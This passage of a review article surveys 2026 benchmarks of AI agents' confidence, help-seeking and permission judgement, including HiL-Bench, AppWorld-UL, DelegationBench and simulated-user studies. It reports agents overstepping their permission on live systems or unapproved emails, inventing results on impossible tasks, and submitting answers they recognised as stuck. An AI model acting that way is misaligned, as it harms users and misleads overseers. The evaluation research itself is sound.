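There is also a limit to how well any agent could distinguish its successes from its failures. The models often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another under identical conditions. If the outcome depends partly on chance, even an agent that understood a task perfectly couldn't predict the result of every run.

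Faulty answer keys make agents look more overconfident than they are. If an agent solves a task and states 95% confidence, but the answer key is wrong, the benchmark records a confident failure. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they compared the full set with the corrected one, calibration improved more clearly than any other measure. Faulty tests might also explain some of the overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro, but a great many tests would have to be faulty to produce gaps of 34 to 55 points after an ordinary review.

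Poor discrimination matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant for someone who checks everything, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

### Knowing and acting on it

An agent's well-founded doubt is useful only if it changes what the agent does. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, both before and after they tried. Both estimates were related to actual correctness, but the length of the models' reasoning did not consistently rise or fall with their confidence.

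This alone doesn't prove that the models were reasoning badly. Extra effort is wasted on hopeless questions as well as easy ones, so the best policy doesn't necessarily put the most effort into the questions where confidence is lowest. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which software acted on the estimates. Cao and colleagues used 100 separate questions to learn when Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates indicated a probable error. In such cases, their program then showed the model its earlier answers and reasons for doubt, had it try again, and finally had it choose among the attempts.

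On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The program averaged 2.4 attempts and $0.78 per question. Making four attempts at every question and choosing among the answers gave 53.7% accuracy at $1.42 per question. Retrying selected questions therefore worked better than making more attempts at every question, although the notes about earlier doubts may also have helped. The estimates were much less useful for choosing among several answers to the same question, so the program hid them at that stage.

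Those were single questions. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, studied the difference between what agents know and how they act. They took tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through shell commands, and from the retail part of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, and altered some so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others have conflicting requirements or a trap that appears only after work begins. They kept the original, feasible tasks in the test so that an agent couldn't succeed by giving up on everything.

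GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 altered Terminal-Bench tasks but met the full standard in only 26. The standard required it to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. The 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle but fell short are not all cases where it knowingly carried on, because it could also fail by giving the wrong reason or not using the required procedure. On HiL-Bench, a benchmark of help-seeking, some agents also say they are stuck and submit anyway.

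Chen, Hayashi and colleagues measured the agent's beliefs separately from its behaviour by asking it how likely a task was to be feasible, in a separate read-only session that did not affect the scored run. They then kept the model unchanged and searched for better scaffolds by varying the prompts and stopping rules. One search rewarded both abandoning impossible tasks and completing feasible ones. On the Terminal-Bench tasks used in that search, the share of impossible tasks handled to the full standard rose from 53% to 77%. On other tasks, the AUROC of the agent's stated beliefs barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.88.

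In the retail tasks, a scaffold chosen only for abandoning impossible tasks and one chosen for both goals produced beliefs of similar quality, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83. Yet on new feasible tasks, the agent completed 28% with the first scaffold and 59% with the second. A test of stated beliefs would have missed a large difference in usefulness. (The runs and the belief questions are different measurements, so the comparison can't show exactly how belief and action came apart.)

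These beliefs are about whether a task is possible, not whether the agent will succeed at it. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.89 on the first question is therefore compatible with the near-chance results Kaddour and colleagues found on the second. An agent can correctly judge that a bug is fixable and still fail to recognize that its own fix is wrong.

An agent can also fail to recognise a correct answer at the end of a run, when it has to choose what to submit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent may submit a flawed revision when the run already contains a correct proof. The paper's system gives decisions about the work to a separate part, which keeps a short account of progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. On three benchmarks of reasoning and proof, this system scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher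 on average than an agent that made each decision in a single step with the same budget. It produced correct solutions more often in most settings, but improved less consistently at choosing which solution to submit.

### How stated confidence can mislead

All of these studies have to ask the model how confident it is, and the number it gives may exist only because they asked. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence of 99% before starting work looks more like a habit of expressing certainty than an estimate. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) notes that models favour round numbers, so the choice of response scale substantially changes how well their confidence appears to track their accuracy. Asking may also affect the work, so an agent being measured may not behave quite like one in use. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average success over five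 models and five benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6% with the simplest way of reporting uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

Some methods have the agent state its confidence at every step, then multiply the results. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%, and fifty give 8%, so a low result may only reflect a long run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested for this by replacing the stated confidences with random numbers, and found that the effect of run length varied between benchmarks.

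An agent's confidence also depends on when it is measured. Before starting the SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 64% on average. Copies of the model that watched the work in progress gave 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three-quarters, while copies that saw only the finished patch gave 61%. The estimates fell similarly in successful and unsuccessful runs, so the decline was almost no help in telling them apart. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence fell below 30% would have ended many runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

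Between the quarter and halfway marks, Claude Opus 4.5 became worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures, with its AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.52. Its calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.19 over the same period, but only because its estimates were falling and passed close to its true success rate of 27%.

Calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to other work, which is the most serious problem for anyone who relies on benchmark results. A statistical correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error on SWE-bench Pro. But the agent's confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures (AUROC 0.58), so the correction did little more than set its confidence near 35%, its approximate success rate on these tasks. On work where the agent succeeded 10% of the time, its corrected confidence would be about 25 percentage points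 too high.

Confidence based on an agent's track record has the same limitation. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) combined GPT-4's stated confidence with its past success rate on each type of task, and updated that rate after every graded answer. The calibration error was 0.051 on easy tasks and 0.132 on hard ones. These are good figures, but the agents could learn from correct answers or a grader, and the benchmark had defined the task types in advance. In use, an agent often never learns whether its answer was right, and it has no track record on a new kind of task.

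Information gaps make this worse. If Agent A from the earlier example always states 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the fixed-task benchmark. In a job where half the tasks have gaps, its confidence is 34 percentage points too high on average. It is 68 points too high on the tasks with gaps, where the agent most needs to recognize that it may be wrong and ask for the missing information.

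## Does an agent ask for help when it should?

An agent that notices a gap can ask somebody for the missing fact, preference or permission. In the `read_table` example, it may need a fact, such as which customer's file caused the crash. The answer doesn't depend on what anybody wants, and the agent might find it in a log. It may need a preference, such as what the function should do with an empty file, which it can't find by searching if nobody has decided yet. Or it may need permission, for instance to install the fix on the live payroll system, even if it knows every relevant fact and is 99% sure that the user would agree.

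The earlier rule for asking weighs the improvement in success against the burden of a question. This works for facts and preferences but less well for permission, because some actions need approval however likely it is. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) therefore lists asking for missing information and confirming a sensitive action as separate decisions, alongside acting, refusing, stopping and recovering from a mistake. Most of the 15 agent benchmarks it reviews test these decisions only indirectly and don't score them.

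### The same task under three conditions

The most detailed test of whether agents ask for facts and preferences is HiL-Bench, which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI describe in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026). They took 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which a model writes database queries to answer questions. Human annotators then introduced three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in total.

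In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. A question about motor racing might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving the time that counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", a region people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

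Every gap had to be plausible in real work, block a correct solution, have one exact answer, and fit the rest of the task. The answer could not appear anywhere in the agent's materials, be easy to guess, or follow from the answer to another gap. Because an experienced programmer would guess a value such as "three retries", annotators couldn't remove it.

Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions:

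- with the gaps and nobody to ask
- with all the missing answers supplied at the start
- with the gaps and a tool for asking questions

Trinh and colleagues used the first two conditions to check the tasks. They kept a task only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time when they had nobody to ask, and if at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. In the third condition, a language model compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the answer, and otherwise it receives "irrelevant question".

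The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Databases, all answers supplied | Databases, agent may ask | Coding, all answers supplied | Coding, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

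The paper's text and Scale AI's blog post give the best results with the question tool as 38% for databases and 12% for coding, which don't match the table. The table is probably right, because a longer leaderboard in the paper's appendix matches it.

Among the newer models on that leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks when it could ask, more than three times Claude Opus 4.6's result, and 27% of the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the coding tasks and 39% of the database tasks. The leaderboard has no full-information scores for either newer model, but GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps in the coding tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4, so better asking probably explains much of GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4.

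### Ask-F1

Success rates don't show how many questions an agent needed. Trinh and colleagues therefore also calculate Ask-F1 from two proportions. Recall, *R*, is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking. Precision, *P*, is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean,

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

With an ordinary average, an agent could raise its score by asking the user too many questions. If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 0.80 and its precision is 0.08. The ordinary average of the two is 0.44, but the harmonic mean is only 0.15 because it stays close to the lower number.

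But the formula treats precision and recall as interchangeable, even though they affect the user differently. For example, two agents could work on tasks with four gaps each, where each useful question resolves a different gap.

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask-F1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Questions per task | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of resolving all four gaps | 0.41 | 0.03 |

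The last row assumes that the agent resolves each gap independently, which gives 0.8⁴ for D and 0.4⁴ for E. If one unresolved gap ruins the work, D succeeds about 16 times as often as E, but the user answers six more questions per task. As before, *V* is the value of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the burden of a question. D is the better agent if 6*c* is less than 0.38(*V* + *L*). Ask-F1 doesn't include *V*, *L* or *c*, so it can't be used to determine which agent a user should prefer.

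Models with a higher Ask-F1 did not always solve more of the coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 (30%) of the four models in the original comparison but solved the most tasks. GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 (36%) and solved almost none. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, and GPT-5.4 asked 1.8.

### How much of the fall is built in?

Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 90.7% to 39.3% depends on two values fixed by HiL-Bench's design. In the earlier formula for success in use, these are *q*, the share of tasks with gaps, and *g*, the chance of succeeding by guessing. HiL-Bench sets *q* to 1 by planting gaps in every task, and holds *g* near zero by discarding tasks that models could pass without asking. The fall therefore doesn't estimate how much worse the model would do at work. In an office where a tenth of requests had gaps, and half of those were guessable, it would lose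 far less.

The number of gaps per task also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have four each on average. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of single attempts and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, close to the 39% it scored. With one gap per task, the same calculation gives 94%. The independence assumption is crude, and it fails badly for GPT-5.4, which solved 17% of the database tasks, compared with about 1% under this calculation. GPT-5.4 presumably resolved every gap in some tasks and hardly any in others. Still, for an agent like Claude Opus 4.6, much of the fall comes from planting several gaps in each task.

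The scoring is also strict about the questions an agent asks. In a check, the language model that answers them rejected about 9% of the questions that people had judged relevant. It addresses only one gap when a question covers two, and it treats very broad questions as irrelevant, where a colleague might be more generous.

None of this undermines the comparison between conditions. The models could solve most of the tasks when they had the answers, and in the third condition they could get the answers by asking, so their failures there come mainly from not asking or from asking badly. HiL-Bench is good evidence that the models in the table often fail to get information they need, but it provides no evidence about how often they need it.

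### Noticing the gap and doing something about it

An agent usually has to find a gap before it can ask about it. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the question tool but no access to the databases or the documents that explain them. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. An agent that explores badly will therefore get a poor Ask-F1 even if it asks about every gap it finds.

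The researchers also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error, and concluded that each family of models has its own pattern. The GPT models usually acted on a false belief without noticing that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` as a measure of stable economic conditions, even though, according to the documentation, the column did not exist in the live database. Claude Opus 4.6 more often explored at length without taking the decisive step. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task, but many were too broad.

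Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *HiL-Bench*, a Scale AI blog post by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), highlights that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where a model pursues the wrong goal or invents information, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure represents nine runs out of 20, all from the condition in which Claude had nobody to ask. When Claude had a tool for asking questions, the figure was eight out of 20.

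The paper's account of Gemini has a similar weakness, because it relies on the share of failures rather than their number. When Gemini gained the question tool, its tool-use failures on database tasks fell from 50 to 17. Failures to issue the essential command fell from 28 to three, while wrong commands fell only from 19 to 14, so the share of failures that involved a wrong command rose from 38% to 82%. Trinh and colleagues take this rise to mean that human help prompted Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly.

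### Training a model to ask

If agents ask poorly out of habit, training might change that. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

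In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. A question raises the expected reward when 0.55*p* is greater than 0.1(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of finding a new gap. This is true when *p* is above about 15%, so the reward encourages rather speculative questions.

Elfeki and colleagues trained separate models on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points for databases and 17 for coding. The models also completed more of the tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the models hadn't simply learned to ask more questions. Each model also asked better questions on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, although these gains were smaller.

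The transfer suggests that the models learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague. Trinh and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. The experiment doesn't establish that, because every training and test task contained several gaps. A model that had learned to assume something is always missing, look for it and ask would also have done well. Testing the model on tasks with no gaps would show whether it asks only when something is missing.

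### What happens with smaller gaps?

*LHAW*, also from Scale AI, tests whether a missing detail matters. A language model divides a complete task into separate pieces of information, and software removes one or two of them. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. *LHAW* classifies the gap as critical if they always fail, harmless if they always succeed in the same way, and divergent if results vary. The researchers discard cases where the shortened request has become a different but sensible task.

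Of 233 shortened tasks based on simulated office work, 146 had a critical gap, 54 had a divergent gap, 15 had a harmless gap, and the other 18 had become different tasks. These proportions overstate how often a missing detail matters, because the procedure tends to remove details that look important and hard to guess.

Removing more information made tasks harder but made asking more useful. On a set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two. When it could ask a simulated user, it solved 73.7% and 80.6%, respectively. Once they could ask, four of the five models tested did better with two pieces missing than with one. This may be because a request missing two pieces looks more incomplete, although the two groups also contained different tasks. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase was sometimes worse than deleting it. Agents often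 assumed they knew which file "the file" meant, for example, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

*LHAW* also casts some doubt on the idea that each model family has a fixed way of failing. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in *LHAW*, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked too few in HiL-Bench. The model versions, tasks and instructions all differ, so any of these could be the reason.

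*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of reasons for asking. Its 516 tasks take place in copies of nine everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify. In some tasks, the request leaves out a detail, such as which of two recently bought shirts to return. In others, the request is impossible, for example because the larger size the user wants is out of stock, and the agent has to find out what the user wants instead. A third group needs the user's approval, and the remaining 210 tasks combine two or three of these situations. An agent passes a task if it asks everything it needs to ask and leaves the apps in the right state. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the six models passed.

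| Model | Missing detail | Impossible request | Approval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.5 | 34.3 | 48.0 | 17.6 |

Among tasks with only one of these situations, all three did worst on those with missing details. An impossible request eventually produces an error or an empty search, and an approval task can state in advance when the agent should check, such as when the price has gone up. If a request could mean either of two shirts, no error or instruction prompts the agent to ask before picking one. These results come from a scaffold in which the model writes code to operate the apps. When Claude Opus 4.7 called the apps' functions one at a time instead, its overall score fell from 48.6% to 27.3%.

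Chen, Trivedi and colleagues chose not to penalise extra questions, because an agent may have a good reason to ask something the designers didn't anticipate. As a result, an agent can ask about everything without penalty. HiL-Bench has the opposite fault, since it counts every unanticipated question as wasted. In failed runs in *AppWorld-UL*, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and fewer than half of the questions they did ask were necessary.

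Like HiL-Bench, *AppWorld-UL* includes runs with all the answers supplied and runs in which the user refuses to answer. This makes it possible to compare the tests by the share of lost performance that asking recovers:

share recovered = (score when the agent may ask − score without answers)/(score with all answers − score without answers).

This is an estimate of *d* in the earlier formula, the chance that an agent fills a gap.

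| Test and model | Without answers | May ask | All answers | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–5% | 39.3% | 90.7% | 40–43% |
| HiL-Bench coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–5% | 9.4% | 69.1% | 7–14% |
| *LHAW*, one piece missing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 100% | 33% |
| *LHAW*, two pieces missing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.7% | 80.6% | 100% | 68% |
| *AppWorld-UL*, GPT-5.5 | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% | 44% |

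The figures are approximate. The 0–5% is HiL-Bench's cutoff for choosing tasks, not a measured score. *LHAW*'s 100% is partly due to choosing tasks that this model had already solved. *AppWorld-UL* applies a slightly stricter standard when the agent may ask, so 44% is probably a little low. The scores without answers range from almost nothing to 60%, depending mostly on how each test was built. Even so, in every row asking recovers only part of what the agent lost, whereas an agent that asked well would recover nearly all of it.

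Asking for help produced a smaller gain on ordinary bug reports. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a result from *Ask or Assume?* by Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster (2026), in which an agent that asks when it is uncertain raised the success rate from 61.2% to 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified tasks with underspecified issues. They describe the system that asked as a scaffold with several agents, so the 8.2-point gain may partly reflect the scaffold and not just the questions. There was also much less room for improvement than in HiL-Bench, because most of the tasks were solvable without the new way of asking.

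### Decisions that come up midway

In all of these tests, somebody deliberately removed or obscured information. But some questions arise only from what the agent has done so far. For example, neither the agent nor the user may know that the cheapest of three suppliers delivers a week late until the agent has collected their quotes. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on building software from incomplete requirements, can't capture such questions because each agent finishes asking before the scored work begins.

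*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) has 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects for teams of agents in which the need for a decision appears during the work. A separate model, called Jarvis, asks the questions instead of the working agent. It watches the work, pauses it when a decision seems to belong to the user, asks one question, and passes the answer back as guidance. A language model with a fixed set of preferences plays the user. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the single-agent tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as Jarvis.

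| Working agent | Alone | With Jarvis | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 0.55 |

Asking less than one question per task on average raised some scores by more than 20 points, so large gains didn't require constant interruption. The gain also depended on which model served as Jarvis. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the working agent, GPT-OSS-120B asked more questions than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.85 against 0.70 per task) but improved the score by only half as much, presumably because it asked about less important things or at worse moments.

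However, the agents working alone had no access to the user after the first message. The experiment therefore compares some help with no help, and doesn't show that a separate model asks better questions than the working agent would have asked. The differences between working agents are also uncertain, because there were only 20 tasks and no margins of error. GPT-5.6 Sol may have gained little because it made poor use of the answers, or because Jarvis intervened less usefully in its runs.

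### Asking for permission

An agent can have all the information it needs and still be wrong to act without permission, so permission needs its own tests. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which an agent can act, ask for approval, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Suppose a user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent can reasonably move a generated thumbnail to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but it should probably check before deleting the thumbnail permanently. The scenarios include 48 pairs like this one, each intended to differ in a single respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result.

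Ten models judged whether to go ahead with a proposed action. When the user's request no longer covered the action, the share of trials in which they chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among three computer science students who judged the same scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These last two ranges are rough because 13 of the 24 scenario pairs that tested stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

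Agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases that suggest missing information. It matched the students' majority view more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its answer in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%). The models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models isn't fair, but it shows that a method can score high on agreement while usually failing to respond to differences that should change its answer.

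Pochampally then gave the models the pair scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for approval in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. The drop doesn't seem to be mainly due to models picking safer actions, which would give them less reason to ask. Two reviewers estimated that about 95% of the models' calls to the proposed tool carried out the scenario's intended action. The cause remains unclear because the tasks also differed from the judgements in hiding the proposed action and never mentioning permission. Even so, an evaluation that only asks models what they would do can make them look more careful than they are.

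When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. They had trouble mostly when they had to infer a limit that the policy didn't state.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study work in which limits often go unstated. They built 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a shared live system. The agents did not have to confirm commands, and nobody was there to answer questions.

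Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, as with "the old one" when several things were old. In the runs where they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time when the target was precisely named, but only 9% of the time when it was vaguest. Raising the potential damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was 65.5% of runs in test areas and 64.0% on shared systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't.

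Disregarding danger isn't always a mistake. Restarting a service on the live system may be right if the user has named that exact service. Under the rule for asking, higher stakes should matter most when the agent is also unsure. The published rates average over clear and unclear targets, so they can't show whether agents became more careful in the cases where they should have. The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary, but this range counts only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, it is 27% to 46%.

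How often an agent asked for help depended on both the model and the scaffold. In the scaffold OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 11% of runs in OpenCode but 32% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This may be because Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but Ji and colleagues did not test that explanation.

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 Flash. The researchers work for Wajo AI, and the test compares the company's assistant, Fo, with these models under minimal instructions, so its favourable results for Fo need independent confirmation. In a typical trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft email that they haven't approved for sending. Each trap has a matching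 case in which acting is right, so an agent can't look trustworthy by doing nothing.

| | Trap runs with an unauthorised action or other breach | Matching runs handled correctly | User's replies per trap run | User's replies per matching run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Fo | 6% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

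All three models consulted the user more often in the traps than in the matching cases, so they partly distinguished the two, but they still overstepped in at least a quarter of the trap runs. Fo overstepped much less, but its users had to reply about twice as often as Claude Opus 5.5's in the traps and more than twice as often in the matching cases, where they always said yes. Fo had the same tools as the three models, so the reduction in breaches came from other parts of its scaffold. The guardrails, which hold some messages until the user approves them, account for the smaller part of the reduction, lowering the breach rate from 12% to 6%.

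## Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

If an agent asks a question and nobody replies, a test can record that it asked, but not whether the question was useful or whether the agent could have used the answer. This is why Huang and colleagues had to estimate the effect of replies. A fuller test of help-seeking needs a person or a simulated user, which is a language model or program that plays the person. The score depends partly on which simulated user is chosen. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% overall, and from 59% to 89% on retail tasks.

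### Four ways to supply the answers

The simplest way to supply the user's replies is a fixed list of questions and answers, like the one Chen, Trivedi and colleagues stored for each task in *AppWorld-UL*. A matching system, such as HiL-Bench's question tool, uses a language model to pick the stored answer, if any, that fits the agent's question. A free simulator, such as the one in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, is a language model that receives a description of the user's situation and goals, then writes the user's side of the conversation. Researchers can also pay people to play the user.

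| Who answers | What stays the same between runs | What is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Every answer | Unforeseen questions get no reply |
| Matching system | The wording of the answers, but not always the choice of answer | Broad questions get no useful reply |
| Free simulator | The instructions, but not the replies | Replies are often too polite and too complete |
| Paid people | The task description | They are acting out somebody else's needs |

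*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a compromise for testing AI companions. The simulated user converses freely but reveals each piece of information only after the agent meets the condition for it.

### One vague question

Suppose an agent repairing `read_table` needs two facts that aren't in the repository: an empty file should produce an empty table, and a file containing only spaces counts as empty. It asks, "Can you tell me more about what you want?"

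A matching system may reject this because it doesn't target either fact. A busy colleague might reply, "Just give me an empty table," without thinking of files that contain only spaces. A free simulator has both facts in its instructions and may supply both. Assume the agent guesses each missing fact correctly 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes.

| Who answers | Facts obtained | Ask-F1 | Chance of success |
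|---|---|---|---|
| Matching system | 0 of 2 | 0 | 9% |
| Person | 1 of 2 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Free simulator | 2 of 2 | 1 | 100% |

The agent asked the same question each time. A second agent that asked two precise questions would get both facts from the free simulator, the matching system or a person, and would always succeed. The two agents would therefore look equally good with the free simulator but score 91 points apart with the matching system. With a person, the gap would be 70 points, or less if the first agent asked a follow-up question.

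*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. GPT-4o, playing the customer, replied in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. A person doing the same task typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish.

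Saying too much doesn't always raise the success rate. Jain and Sandhu's simulators had instructions to wait until the agent asked for information, and ignoring this was their most common fault. It changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and not in a consistent direction, perhaps because the agent would have asked for a name or phone number anyway. But in successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The simulator had done some of the information-gathering that the test was supposed to measure, and the success rate didn't show it. (Real customers also volunteer their names, so following this instruction doesn't make a simulator realistic. Jain and Sandhu claim only to measure how well simulators follow their instructions.)

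### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does equally well with real and simulated users. They used τ-bench's retail tasks, such as exchanging a skateboard or cancelling part of an order, with GPT-4o as the agent. A conversation counted as a success if the shop's database ended in exactly the expected state and the agent had given the customer all the required information.

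The researchers ran all 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from none out of five to five out of five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks, using instructions with names and personality hints removed. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22.

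The overall averages were close: the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% of the time with Americans. But when Seshadri and colleagues compared the two rates at each level of difficulty, they found an average difference of 15.1 percentage points, which they call the calibration error. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time. These errors were in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out in the overall averages.

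Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that scored zero would score higher in a repeat with the same simulator. Chance doesn't explain the shortfall on the tasks that scored 60%. They were below the 68% average for all retail tasks, so a repeat would be more likely to raise their score than lower it.

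Results also varied between groups. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so the study can't separate the effects of dialect from those of race.

| Age of US participants | Standard American English: success | Standard American English: calibration error, in points | AAVE: success | AAVE: calibration error, in points |
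|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

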